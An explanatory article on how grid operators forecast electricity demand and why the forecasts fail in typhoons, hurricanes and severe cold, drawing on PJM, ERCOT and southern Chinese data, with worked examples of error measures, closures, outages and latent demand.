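# Why electricity demand forecasts fail in typhoons and other extreme weather, and how grid operators correct them

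## How a grid operator forecasts tomorrow's demand

Short-term load forecasting estimates how much electricity a power system's customers will use over the coming hours and days. Load is the electric power customers are drawing at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Engineers fit statistical models to past load and weather, and grid operators, which keep supply and load in balance over a region, use the forecasts to schedule power plants. The forecasts are good on ordinary days but can be badly wrong in typhoons, severe cold and similar disruptions, sometimes even when the weather forecast is good, because the event changes what people do, cuts off their power, or falls outside the data engineers used to train the models.

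PJM operates the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia. It serves more than 67 million people, according to *Load Forecasting*, its current description of how it forecasts demand. It publishes its forecasting methods and forecast errors.

### Why operators need the number a day early

A power system stores little of the electricity it carries, so generators have to match what customers use second by second. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency drops below its standard value, which is 60 cycles per second in North America; if generation exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Small deviations are constant and harmless, but a large one can trip protective equipment that disconnects power plants or customers, and one disconnection can set off others. To guard against this, the North American Electric Reliability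 Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grids, does not allow an operator to exceed its imbalance limits for more than 30 minutes at a stretch (Smith and Kimmel 2026, in *System Operations Report*, a monthly PJM review).

Plants that are already running can correct a small imbalance within minutes. Starting a cold plant takes longer, many hours for a large steam unit, and its owner may also have to buy fuel. Schwarz, Fitzpatrick and Barrett (2025), in *Uncertainty in Operations*, note that the main deadline for booking pipeline gas for the next day is 2 p.m., and that gas is usually harder to get afterwards. Most decisions about which plants will run tomorrow therefore have to be made today, using a day-ahead forecast, which predicts tomorrow's load hour by hour.

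PJM decides which plants to run in two stages. In the day-ahead market, which closes at 11:00, companies that supply customers bid for the power they expect to need, and the market selects enough plants to cover the bids. This stage does not use PJM's own forecast. At 18:00 PJM runs a reliability assessment, in which it compares its forecast with the plants the market has selected and orders more to start if they fall short. PJM (2025) reported in an update on winter operations that bids were 5% to 11% below its forecast in the cold spell of 18 to 23 January 2025. For 22 January, Schwarz and colleagues give a forecast peak of 145,104 MW against bids of 133,802 MW, a difference of 11,302 MW, or about 7,300 MW after adding transmission losses to the bids.

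Two days earlier, on the evening of 20 January, the peak load fell between the bids and the forecast. PJM (2025) lists bids of 129,722 MW and a forecast of 139,089 MW for that evening. The load peaked at 133,503 MW, according to Schwarz and colleagues, so the forecast was about 4% too high.

A forecast that is too high costs money because plants start, burn fuel and stand by to supply power that customers never use. When market prices do not cover the costs of a plant that ran on PJM's orders, PJM pays the difference, known as uplift. In a review of the January cold, PJM (2025) put uplift at $47.0 million for 19 January and $97.5 million for 20 January. Forecast error accounts for only an unknown part of those payments, since gas in the eastern part of the region was also very expensive that weekend.

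A forecast that is too low puts reliability at risk because too few plants are running. The operator then draws on reserves (generating capacity held ready for such surprises), followed by imports and emergency measures, and cuts customers off as a last resort. Smith and Kimmel counted 34 "shortage cases" in February 2026, which are dispatch runs in which reserves fell short of the requirement, and listed load above forecast as a factor in all of them. Twelve occurred on 9 February, when the day-ahead forecast of the peak was within 3% of the outcome. Dispatch runs use a newer forecast for the next few hours, so the count does not directly measure day-ahead error, but it does suggest that a modest error can contribute to a shortage when load is rising steeply in the morning.

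### The basic load model

Most load models are elaborations of one equation. In its simplest form it has a calendar term, a temperature curve and a term for recent load:

*L*(*t*) = *C*(hour, day type) + *f*(*T*(*t*)) + *b* × *L*(*t* − 24) + *e*(*t*)

Here *L*(*t*) is the load in hour *t*. The calendar term *C* has a separate value for each hour of each type of day, because load follows people's routines. According to PJM's *Load Forecasting & Weather* (2019), training slides for grid workers, average load is lowest on Sundays, then Saturdays, and Mondays and Fridays differ from the other weekdays. Load is lower on holidays than on ordinary weekdays, and harder to forecast because each holiday occurs so rarely.

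The temperature curve *f* converts the forecast temperature *T*(*t*) into megawatts of demand. The curve is roughly U-shaped because demand is lowest in mild weather and rises when people run air conditioners in the heat or electric heaters in the cold.

The third term takes a share *b* of the load at the same hour the day before. It stands in for influences that the calendar and temperature don't capture, such as a new factory or a school vacation. At 18:00, today's load for 20:00 is not yet known, so for tomorrow's late hours the forecaster has to use an earlier day's load or today's forecast. The residual, *e*(*t*), is the actual load minus the forecast load in one hour.

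With invented numbers, suppose *C* is 50,000 MW for 18:00 on a winter weekday, the curve *f* adds 25,000 MW at 20°F, *b* is 0.5, and yesterday's load at 18:00 was 120,000 MW. The forecast is then 50,000 + 25,000 + 0.5 × 120,000 = 135,000 MW. Engineers "train" the model by choosing the *C*, *f* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared residuals over several years of records.

Working models have more inputs. *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) lists dew point (a measure of humidity), wind speed, cloud cover, the change in temperature over the surrounding three hours, the current load, and the load at the same hour yesterday and on the last weekday. Some effects take days to build. According to PJM's training slides, buildings two or three days into a hot spell still hold heat from the days before, so air conditioners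 switch on earlier and stay on later at the same outdoor temperature.

Errors in the weather forecast cause errors in the load forecast through the curve relating load to temperature. In an overview of its short-term forecasting, PJM (2023) plotted load against temperature for weekday daytime hours from July 2021 to July 2022 and marked four slopes of about 400, 900, 1,300 and 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit, with the steepest on hot days. For winter, Mooney (2025), in *Winter Loads in 2025 Long-Term Load Forecast*, found that weekday peaks changed by an average of about 1,050 MW per degree over the three winters to 2024/25.

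If the temperature forecast for a summer afternoon is 3°F too cool, load will be about 3 × 2,600 = 7,800 MW above the demand forecast. That is 5% of a 154,000 MW peak, roughly PJM's present summer maximum. In deep winter, a 3°F error changes the demand forecast by about 3,150 MW, a little over 2% of a 140,000 MW peak. In an older PJM article, *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, the meteorologist Elizabeth Anastasio explained that engineers feed some of PJM's neural networks the forecast temperature plus and minus a couple of degrees, and that the spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

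The slope is itself an estimate. In Mooney's comparison, the model behind PJM's long-term forecast has a slope of about 975 MW per degree, against the 1,050 MW in the record. Over a 20-degree drop, that 75 MW gap grows to 1,500 MW, which a perfect weather forecast would not remove.

### PJM's forecasting system

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), written after a severe storm in December 2022, gives the fullest account of the daily routine. Six days ahead, PJM starts to receive hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations from three vendors. It averages the three, giving more weight to vendors that have performed better. It then feeds the average into a set of load models trained on three years of history and combines their load forecasts using a second weighted average. PJM repeats this process every hour as new load readings and weather forecasts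 arrive.

PJM's 2023 overview names eight models, four of them neural networks, though another of its slides lists the total as 15. *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (McMenamin and Monforte, 1998), written when utilities were beginning to adopt the method, describes a neural network as a flexible nonlinear equation that can be estimated with nonlinear least squares. Its advantage over the basic model is that it can capture interactions between variables. In the basic model, an extra degree adds the same number of megawatts at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m., while a neural network can let the effect vary with the hour. One of PJM's four neural networks uses temperature, another uses an index that combines temperature with humidity, and PJM configured the other two for sudden changes in the weather.

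In addition to the networks, two pattern-matching tools search the archive for past days that resemble tomorrow. One of them, the Similar Day Lookup, lists several candidate days for the operator to choose from. Anastasio said this tool often does best on holidays. The last two of the eight are blends that give the most weight to the models that have done best.

PJM's forecasters and dispatchers then adjust the result by hand before it becomes the official forecast at 18:00. During the operating day, PJM draws a smooth curve from the latest measured loads into the hourly forecast. The curve gives a load value for every five minutes of the next six hours, and dispatch software uses it to set the output of running plants.

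The outline has changed little since. PJM's current description, from 2026, has the same hourly forecast for seven days and five-minute forecast for six hours, now with about 30 weather stations and an aim of staying within 3% of actual use. The models may have changed more. Wu and colleagues tested XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on seven years of history and tested it month by month from April 2023 to May 2024. In two comparisons over the whole region, the production forecast had a root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors) of 1,909 and 1,835 MW. XGBoost had 1,523 and 1,267 MW, about a quarter lower overall. They do not specify whether XGBoost received forecast temperatures or actual ones, which would make it look more accurate than it would be in practice. It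 is also unclear whether PJM put the method into daily use, since PJM refers only to "machine-learning technology" in its current description.

XGBoost beat the production forecast in every large zone except Dominion, in Virginia, where data centers drew an average of 2,700 MW in 2022 and 3,200 MW in 2023. Load there was rising for reasons unrelated to weather or the calendar. Wu and colleagues trained a second, deliberately weak model to estimate XGBoost's error from its forecast and the hour of the day, then added that estimate to the forecast. The correction helped considerably in Dominion and made no difference elsewhere.

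### Measuring the error

Percentage error is forecast minus actual, divided by actual. A negative error means that the forecast was below the load, an under-forecast, and a positive error means an over-forecast. PJM plots its errors the same way round. (The residual, actual minus forecast, has the opposite sign.) Take three hours of one day:

| Hour | Actual load (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Forecast minus actual (MW) | Percentage error |
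|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 80,000 | 80,800 | +800 | +1% |
| Midday | 100,000 | 102,000 | +2,000 | +2% |
| Evening peak | 140,000 | 128,800 | −11,200 | −8% |

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the percentage errors, ignoring their signs, which gives (1 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 3.7%. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual loads, which gives 14,000 / 320,000 = 4.4%. WAPE is higher because the largest error fell in the hour with the most load, and MAPE weights every hour equally. Both averages understate the evening error of 8%, which left operators 11,200 MW short. Operators therefore also report the error at the daily peak.

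In January 2026, PJM's average forecast error was 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the peak, according to the February issue of *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026). On a peak of 130,000 MW, 1.87% is about 2,400 MW, the output of two large nuclear reactors. For the neighbouring months in the table, the figures for October 2025, December, February, April, May and June come from Smith and Kimmel, and those for March and July come from Smoker and Kimmel.

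| Month | All hours | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.02% | 1.26% |
| December 2025 | 1.78% | 1.57% |
| January 2026 | 1.73% | 1.87% |
| February 2026 | 1.76% | 1.71% |
| March 2026 | 1.75% | 1.68% |
| April 2026 | 1.44% | 1.33% |
| May 2026 | 1.34% | 1.48% |
| June 2026 | 1.63% | 2.09% |
| July 2026 | 1.60% | 1.77% |

These scores are for the finished 18:00 forecast, which includes weather forecast errors and manual adjustments, so they are a poor measure of how the models would do alone. They are also monthly averages, and errors on single days vary widely. In January and February 2026 the forecast missed the daily peak by more than 3% on eight days out of 59, about once a week. A 4% miss on one day is therefore unwelcome but fairly ordinary at PJM, though a 10% miss would be unusual.

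Smith and Kimmel attribute seven of those eight misses to temperatures that differed from the weather forecast. The exception was 20 January, just after a holiday weekend, when demand was lower than expected even though the weather was colder. A more accurate temperature forecast would not have prevented that miss.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians use the term covariate shift when a model's inputs, such as temperature, take values that are rare or absent in its training data. On 23 December 2022, temperatures in PJM's region fell 29°F in 12 hours, the steepest drop in a decade according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. Models trained on three years of history therefore had no comparable fall in their training data.

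Concept shift occurs when the same inputs correspond to a different load than before because behaviour or the network has changed. Data centers have caused a gradual shift in Virginia, where load was higher on a 40°F weekday morning in 2024 than on an identical morning in 2019.

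## What typhoons and hurricanes do to electricity demand

Typhoons and hurricanes are the same kind of storm, a tropical cyclone; the name depends on the ocean. During one, wind and rain reach values that hardly occur in a forecasting model's training data (covariate shift). At the same time, the usual relationship between load, temperature and day of the week changes (concept shift), because offices close and some customers lose power. Most of these disruptions lower load, so a model that misses them forecasts too high. They also begin before the wind arrives and continue after it drops, so wind speed is a poor guide to their timing.

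### Preparation and official warnings

The day before a typhoon can be hot and still because air often sinks and warms around the storm's outer edge. Air conditioning then raises load, and a model with a good temperature forecast will predict the increase. Preparation for the storm has a less certain effect, which doesn't show up in temperature, wind or rain data. Households add a little load by cooking and charging batteries, while heavy industry removes some as it starts to shut down.

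Some industry on the Texas coast shut down or cut output because of Hurricane Beryl, which made landfall there early on 8 July 2024. S&P Global (2024) reported that the Houston Ship Channel stopped operating late on 7 July. Gas deliveries to the Texas plants that liquefy natural gas for export fell from almost 4.2 billion cubic feet a day on 6 July to 2.3 billion on 7 and 8 July. Citgo had also cut output at its refinery in Corpus Christi, well down the coast from where Beryl came ashore. Companies have to prepare for the forecast track, and three and a half days before landfall the National Hurricane Center still expected the storm to head for northeastern Mexico, according to Woodfin's (2024) *System Operations Update*, a presentation to the board of ERCOT, which operates the grid in most of Texas. The shutdowns and cuts probably reduced load on the grid, but by an unknown amount. S&P Global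 gives no electricity figures for these sites, and many refineries generate part of their own power.

Official warnings can shift electricity demand before a storm arrives. Schools and most offices in Hong Kong close when the Hong Kong Observatory raises tropical cyclone signal No. 8, which indicates mean winds of 63 km/h or more. The Observatory raised it for Super Typhoon Ragasa at 2:20 p.m. on 23 September 2025, when the storm's center was still about 380 km away, or some 17 hours at its speed of about 22 km/h (香港天文台, 2025). It expected the weather to worsen quickly only later in the day. As people went home that afternoon, load would have started to fall in office districts and would have risen in residential blocks, mostly for reasons that temperature and wind readings could not have captured.

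### Closures

When offices, schools and factories close, load usually falls, because people at home use less electricity than the workplaces they left. These closures are public decisions, and weather variables don't record when or where they take effect.

Shenzhen, the manufacturing city across the border from Hong Kong, closed in stages. Schools shut for the whole of 23 and 24 September (Shenzhen Daily, *Authorities close schools and suspend public transport ahead of typhoon*, 2025). Workplaces, businesses and markets closed at 2 p.m. on the 23rd. The last metro trains left at 6 p.m., and the rest of public transport stopped at 8 p.m. (Shenzhen Daily, *Super typhoon pauses activity in city*, 2025). Ragasa made landfall at about 5 p.m. the next day in Yangjiang, farther west along the coast (Shenzhen Government Online, *Traffic resumes on Shenzhen–Zhongshan Link and other typhoon-hit roads*,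 2025), about 27 hours after Shenzhen's workplaces closed.

The basic load model's calendar term would have given 23 September the value for an ordinary Tuesday. That would have been roughly right for the morning, before the offices closed, except for the schools. A Sunday value would have been more accurate for the afternoon, though still imperfect, since shops and trains run on Sundays.

Where shutdowns happen affects demand as much as when they happen. Caixin's *Guangdong Braces for Super Typhoon With Mass Shutdowns* (2025) reports that by noon that day, authorities had ordered shutdowns in 12 of the 21 cities in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. *Coastal regions brace for powerful Typhoon Ragasa* (Qiu, 2025) reports that most of the coastal cities suspended production and business as well as school. A forecaster predicting load for the whole province would have needed to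 know which cities were closing and how much of the province's industry they contained. Two neighbouring cities with the same temperature, wind and rain at 3 p.m. can have very different loads if only one has sent its workers home.

In Shenzhen, the strong wind and the closure came most of a day apart, so a model can't reliably use wind to infer closure. Heavy rain is also an unreliable sign, since a violent thunderstorm can bring as much rain as a typhoon to a city whose offices stay open.

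The decisions can also come after the forecast is fixed. Shenzhen's flood prevention headquarters set out the transport times in a notice dated 23 September. An operator that had fixed its forecast at 18:00 the evening before, as PJM does, could not have used the notice. By then the metro company had said only that it might stop its trains.

### Measured closures in southern China

*EWELD* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest open record of how businesses use electricity in typhoons. The record contains readings taken every 15 minutes between June 2016 and August 2022 from 386 industrial and commercial customers in three cities in southern China. Nearly two-thirds of the customers are manufacturers. Liu and colleagues matched the readings with local weather records, marked 5,741 periods of extreme weather, and sorted them into 20 types such as high heat, heavy rain and typhoon.

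Liu and colleagues plotted a primary school's electricity use on two days in 2018, one with a severe tropical storm and one with a strong typhoon, each against the day before and the same weekday a week earlier. Use tended to be lower on the storm days, which they attribute to the school closing once it receives a warning. Heat and humidity raised its use because the school ran its air conditioners and fans harder. They show the drop in a graph but give no percentage. A school also responds to a closure order more completely than most customers, whereas a hospital stays open and a factory with furnaces may need hours to wind down. The case therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size across a city.

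*EWELD* defines a typhoon as having winds above 73 mph and a strong typhoon as having winds above 93 mph, but the highest wind speed in its almost eight years of records for the school's city was 58 mph. In another of the three cities it was 38 mph, below even the 39 mph threshold for a tropical storm. (Liu and colleagues removed outliers from the weather data, so the true maximum may be somewhat higher.) They do not discuss this mismatch, but the "strong typhoon" label on the school's day presumably came from a separate list they compiled of about 60 storms that passed within 500 km of the cities. If so, the school closed for a storm whose strongest winds never reached the local weather station, and that station's wind speed would have given a model little basis for lowering its forecast.

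*EWELD* does not record closures. Its weather files contain temperature, dew point, humidity, wind, gusts, pressure and a short description such as "Heavy Rain". Other researchers cannot easily add the closures from old news reports, because Liu and colleagues withheld the names of the cities to protect the customers. The dataset is also less useful for studying outages, because Liu and colleagues filled missing readings with the last valid one. If a meter stopped reporting when its supply failed, the cleaned record would show the customer still drawing power.

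*EWELD* also leaves out homes. *A Large-Scale Residential Load Dataset in a Southern Province of China* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides household data for the same part of the country, with heatwaves as its main example of extreme weather. Household use should rise during a closure, so scaling up *EWELD*'s businesses to a whole city would overstate the fall in demand. Businesses do account for much of southern China's demand, though. The region's grid set load records on four consecutive days in late May 2026, and Zhang, in *Heatwave, Industrial Demand Push Southern China's Power Use to New Highs*, attributes them to strong demand from industry and services as well as to the heat.

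### Cooler air and lost supply

When the storm arrives, cloud and rain cool the air, and in summer load falls as air conditioners work less. Ordinary load models handle this part of the storm best because the temperature forecast includes it. Where many homes have solar panels, cloud also raises load by a smaller amount, because the panels produce less and the homes draw more from the grid. On the day of Beryl's landfall, ERCOT expected systemwide solar output to peak below 12.5 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), compared with almost 17.5 GW the day before, according to S&P Global. Those figures describe supply, but the same cloud would also have reduced output from rooftop panels. Forecasters can use cloud-cover data to detect this effect.

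Load then falls again as wind brings down trees and power lines, cutting off customers beyond the break. Wind data help forecast this drop only when combined with knowledge of the network, as two storms illustrate.

Typhoon Mangkhut was the most intense to hit Hong Kong since 1946, according to World Energy Council's *Typhoon Mangkhut Extreme weather conditions* (2019). The city's highest warning, signal No. 10, was in force for ten hours on 16 September 2018, the second-longest spell since the Second World War, after 11 hours in 1999 (Hong Kong Observatory's *Report on Super Typhoon Mangkhut (1822)*). Even so, only about 40,000 customers of CLP Power, the larger of the city's two electricity companies, lost supply, according to the company's own *Super Typhoon Mangkhut* (2018). CLP Power serves more than 80% of Hong Kong's people, or roughly six million. If each customer account represents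 three people, the outages affected about 2% of the people it serves.

Beryl was a much weaker storm, in the lowest hurricane category, with sustained winds of 80 mph at landfall. By that afternoon, more than 2.2 million customers of CenterPoint Energy, Houston's electricity distributor, had no power, nearly 85% of the total.

The type of network probably explains much of the difference. Overhead lines make up a little over 30% of CLP's network, according to the World Energy Council. CenterPoint Energy's *Electric Service Restoration Update* (2024) describes damage to thousands of poles, lines and other equipment, and crews removing fallen trees across the area. Researchers build separate models to predict outages. *From Forecast to Action* (2025), which presents one such model, mentions that 1.9 million users in China's Fujian province lost power during Typhoon Doksuri in 2023.

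So few customers in Hong Kong lost power during Mangkhut that cooler air and closures must account for nearly all of any fall in the city's load. The storm came on a Sunday, when most offices and schools were closed anyway, so it would probably have caused a larger forecast error on a weekday. CLP's statements from those days give customer numbers but no load in megawatts. Other Asian utilities' public reports on typhoons also usually describe outages and repairs, and readers cannot work out a load curve from them.

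### An uneven recovery

Load starts to climb once the storm has passed, at different speeds in different places, but little of this recovery shows up in weather data. On the Monday after Mangkhut, a model would have received weather data for a mild, calm day. The Observatory lowered its warning from No. 8 to No. 3 that day, but the main bus companies kept most of their services suspended (SCMP's *Hong Kong begins slow recovery after Typhoon Mangkhut batters city*). At 3 p.m. about 13,500 customers were still without power, many of them in remote areas where fallen trees blocked the roads (CLP Power's *Power Restoration Arrangements after Super Typhoon Mangkhut* (2018)).

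Load returns unevenly partly because of the order of repairs. When Typhoon Champi struck Taiwan in October 2026, the state utility Taipower first repaired the substations that feed whole districts, then main lines, then branch lines. It gave priority to railways, water and telephones (張, 2026, *薔琵颱風強風豪雨致災釀14.6萬戶停電 台電啟動跨區支援機制加速搶修復電*). Load therefore tends to return in jumps at first, when a single repair reconnects thousands of customers, and slowly later, when each repair reconnects a few homes.

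The speed of repairs also depends on how soon crews can reach the damage. Typhoon Bavi crossed the Chinese province of Zhejiang in July 2026 and left it at 11 a.m. on the 12th. The province's grid company, 国网浙江电力 (2026), describes a line near Yueqing that failed in the early hours. Fallen trees had blocked the mountain road. Inspectors went in at 6 a.m., crews started repairs at 8:20, and the surrounding villages had power again at 3 p.m., four hours after the typhoon left. Across China, more than 8 million customers lost power in July's typhoons and other storms, and utilities had reconnected all of them by 30 July (孙 and 陈 (2026), in *7月以来极端天气影响的受灾用户已全部恢复供电*).

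Outage totals like these are easy to misuse in a load forecast because they include households whose power has already been restored. By 11 a.m. on 11 July, Bavi had cut off 138,951 households in Taiwan, but Taipower had already reconnected 94,133 of them, according to 中央社's *颱風巴威災情逾13萬戶停電 台電：4.4萬戶待復電* (2026). Only the remaining 44,818 were missing from the load at that hour, so a forecaster who subtracted the full total would have removed about three times as many households as were without power.

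### Metered load and latent demand

When a household loses power, its meter records no consumption, even if every appliance is switched on. Latent demand is the load there would be if no customer had lost supply. During outages, it exceeds the metered load by the amount the disconnected customers would be using.

The grid operator has to match generation to the metered load, because running enough plants for the latent demand would produce a surplus. Restoration crews, however, have to plan for latent demand because they are about to reconnect it. When power returns after a few hours' outage in hot weather, every air conditioner and refrigerator on a line starts at once. The line's load is then briefly higher than it was before the storm, an effect engineers call cold load pickup. Crews may have to reconnect a district in sections to avoid overloading the equipment.

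No meter measures latent demand, so analysts have to estimate it. *How Much Demand Flexibility Could Have Spared Texas from the 2021 Outage?* (2022), a study of the blackouts during severe winter cold, subtracts the actual load from the forecast ERCOT had made seven days earlier and treats the difference as unserved demand. The method is simple and uses public data, but any error in the forecast carries over into the estimate. In a typhoon, it would also count factories that were ordered to close as customers that had lost power.

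*Protecting the Texas power grid from tropical cyclones* (2023) instead calculates demand from a simulated grid. It simulates 10,000 versions of each hurricane and, after each round of line failures, adds up the demand of the customers still connected. The total falls only when lines fail, so it reflects the effect of outages but not of closures or cooler air.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a city's load is normally 10,000 MW at 3 p.m. on a summer weekday, and a typhoon reduces it in three steps.

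| Effect | Calculation | Load (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weekday | | 10,000 |
| Cooler air removes 8% | 10,000 × 0.92 | 9,200 |
| Closures remove 15% of what remains | 9,200 × 0.85 | 7,820 |
| Outages remove 5% of the rest | 7,820 × 0.95 | 7,429 |

A model with temperature as its only weather input predicts a load of 9,200 MW, even with a perfect temperature forecast. The actual load is 7,429 MW, so the prediction is 1,771 MW, or 24%, too high.

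Latent demand, the load after cooling and closures but before outages, is 7,820 MW. Of the 1,771 MW error, closures account for 1,380 MW and outages for 391 MW. A forecaster who knew about the outages but not the closures would forecast 8,740 MW, which is 18% too high, while one who knew about the closures but expected no outages would forecast 7,820 MW, about 5% too high. An analyst who treated the original forecast as latent demand would report 1,771 MW of unserved demand, more than four times the true figure.

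Multiplying the effects assumes that each one reduces demand by the same share for every kind of customer, which may not be true. An office that has closed and switched off its air conditioning uses no less electricity when the weather cools. An outage removes almost no load if it hits an idle factory, but more than usual if it hits a housing estate full of people sent home from work. The shares also change by the hour, and closures have the largest effect during working hours.

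### Hurricane Beryl in Houston

Beryl is better documented than the Asian typhoons because ERCOT and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publish load data. ERCOT's highest hourly demand fell by about a third, from 81 gigawatt-hours on 1 July to 55 on 8 July, the day of landfall, according to EIA's *U.S. hourly electricity demand peaked in July with widespread heatwaves* (2024). (A gigawatt-hour used in one hour is an average load of 1 GW.)

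The comparison exaggerates the storm's effect, because 1 July had the highest peak of the month, according to ERCOT's monthly overview (2024). S&P Global also compared 8 July with the 2019 to 2023 average for that date, which was 69.1 GW, and found a fall of 20%. This probably understates the effect, because Texas demand has been growing. The record peak rose from 85.5 GW in 2023 to 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). Beryl therefore probably reduced the statewide peak by between a fifth and a third.

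ERCOT forecast a peak of barely 55 GW at 12:30 p.m. on 8 July, and the metered figure matched. By then Beryl had been ashore for more than eight hours, and the load readings already reflected the outages. The forecast therefore shows how well an operator can predict demand within the day, but it doesn't indicate the size of the day-ahead error.

Demand fell much further near the coast. Woodfin charts load in ERCOT's Coast zone, which includes Houston, from 3 to 17 July and labels three points: 21,600 MW, 4,900 MW and 20,700 MW. These appear to be a high before the storm, the low around landfall and a high after recovery. Load dropped 77% from the first point to the second, though some of that is the normal swing between afternoon and early morning. Outages were clearly the main cause, unlike in the invented example, where they reduced demand by only 5%.

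Cooler weather must have reduced demand elsewhere in the state. At its low, the Coast zone's load was down 16,700 MW. Even if it had still been that low when statewide load peaked on 8 July, more than 9,000 MW of the statewide fall would remain unexplained. Few customers outside the storm's path had lost power. Oncor, which delivers electricity to more than 4 million customers, had 10,318 without power. A model with a good temperature forecast could have predicted much of the decline in those areas and still been badly wrong in Houston.

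The low load left ERCOT with a surplus. Woodfin reports that reserves on running plants stayed high throughout the storm and that it caused no system-wide reliability problems, although 127 transmission circuits tripped at some point during it. According to S&P Global, wholesale prices in Houston averaged minus 15 cents per megawatt-hour through noon, which means that generators on average paid to keep running. The five-year average for the date was $93.46.

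CenterPoint's customers regained power over more than a week. S&P Global reported the outage counts for 8 and 12 July. S&P Global's *Texas regulators mull CenterPoint's power system challenges with Beryl* (2024) gives the count for 15 July, and The Texas Tribune's *More than 88,000 CenterPoint customers have no power one week after hurricane* (2024) gives the count for 16 July.

| Date (July 2024) | CenterPoint customers without power | Approximate share of all its customers |
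|---|---|---|
| 8 | More than 2,200,000 | 85% |
| 12 | 854,318 | 33% |
| 15 | More than 260,000 | 10% |
| 16 | More than 88,000 | 3% |

By 12 July the weather had turned hot again. S&P Global reported that day that 12 counties in East Texas were under heat advisories, and that heat and humidity would likely make Houston feel like 102°F on the 13th. Statewide load was still below the 2019 to 2023 average for the date. A third of CenterPoint's customers could not run the air conditioners they would otherwise have been using, so latent demand was well above the metered load. A model based on temperature alone would again have forecast too high, four days after the winds had passed.

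The utility's repair schedule was a better guide. On the evening of 12 July, CenterPoint expected to have restored power to about 85% of affected customers by the end of the 14th. Judging by the count for the 15th, it had restored power to up to 88%. ERCOT expected statewide load to return above the five-year average on 14 and 15 July, when most of Houston was due to have power again.

The last customers to get power back affect a load forecast much less. CenterPoint had no firm date for restoring power to about 45,000 homes and businesses, some of which would wait until the end of the second week. If each used 4 kilowatts on a hot afternoon, they would add 180 MW, less than 1% of the Coast zone's load after recovery.

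## How a model trained on past data goes wrong

Temperature was a poor guide to Houston's load in the week after Hurricane Beryl because hundreds of thousands of customers had no power, and weather readings could not show that. Missing information like this is one of six common sources of error in load models. The other five are errors in the weather forecast, conditions beyond the training record, training that minimizes average error, rare conditions that occur together, and storm days left in the training data. Some make the forecast too high and others too low, and more data would fix only some of them.

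### Errors from the weather forecast

Part of a load forecast's error comes from the weather forecast and the rest from the load model. Engineers can separate the two by rerunning the model after the event with the weather that occurred. This rerun, a backcast, divides the error as follows:

forecast − actual = (forecast − backcast) + (backcast − actual)

The first bracket is the error caused by the weather forecast, since only the weather input differs between the forecast and the backcast. The second is the model error, which would remain even with a perfect weather forecast. The backcast must use the same recent load readings as the original forecast, because newer readings would improve it for reasons unrelated to the weather.

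Here are two invented winter evenings:

| | First evening (MW) | Second evening (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 130,000 | 139,000 |
| Backcast | 137,000 | 146,000 |
| Actual load | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Weather-caused error | −7,000 | −7,000 |
| Model error | −3,000 | +6,000 |
| Total error | −10,000 (−7.1%) | −1,000 (−0.7%) |

The weather-caused error was the same on both evenings. On the second, a model error in the opposite direction offset most of it, so the forecast looked excellent even though both parts of it were poor.

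The split between weather error and model error also depends on how much load the model adds for each degree of cold. If each 1°F drop adds 1,050 MW but the model adds only 975 MW, a temperature forecast that is 5°F too warm makes the load forecast 5,250 MW too low. In the backcast, 4,875 MW of that counts as weather error and the remaining 375 MW as model error.

*Forecast vs Actual Fall & Winter 23-24* (Cobb, 2024) describes a backcast in which PJM ran the actual weather from September 2023 to February 2024 through its 2024 long-term load model. The mean absolute percentage error was 1.9% over all hours and 1.78% at the daily peaks, so an average error of nearly 2% can remain even when a model uses observed weather instead of a forecast. PJM's day-ahead forecasts have errors of about the same size, but they come from different models, so the difference between the two figures does not measure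 how much error weather forecasts add.

Published accuracy figures often leave out the error that comes from weather forecasts. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, notes that most academic studies test load models with actual temperatures, which no operator has the day before. Li built 100 versions of a regression model for a utility on the US east coast and compared two ways of choosing among them, by accuracy with actual temperatures and with the temperature forecasts the utility had bought. Choosing with the purchased forecasts reduced later errors by an average of 2.4%, which would turn a MAPE of 4.0% into 3.9%. The gain is small, but it shows that the model that is most accurate with actual temperatures isn't always the most accurate in use. Li also found that temperature forecasts could stay too high or too low for long stretches, so errors in neighbouring hours often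 add up instead of cancelling.

### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas physics-based models calculate how air, heat and moisture move. The AI models are often more accurate on average. But a storm stronger than any in their training data is a covariate shift for them too, and their errors carry over into load forecasts that rely on them.

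Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything on record. They retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on global data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. They tested both versions, and a third trained on the full record, on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

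The full and control versions forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. In the version trained without strong storms, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms went below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version weakened it. The control version's success rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. All three versions scored about the same on global weather, and the one without strong storms matched the full version on storm tracks, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the failure.

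A load forecaster who relied on such a forecast would expect too few closures and outages, and would therefore overestimate load.

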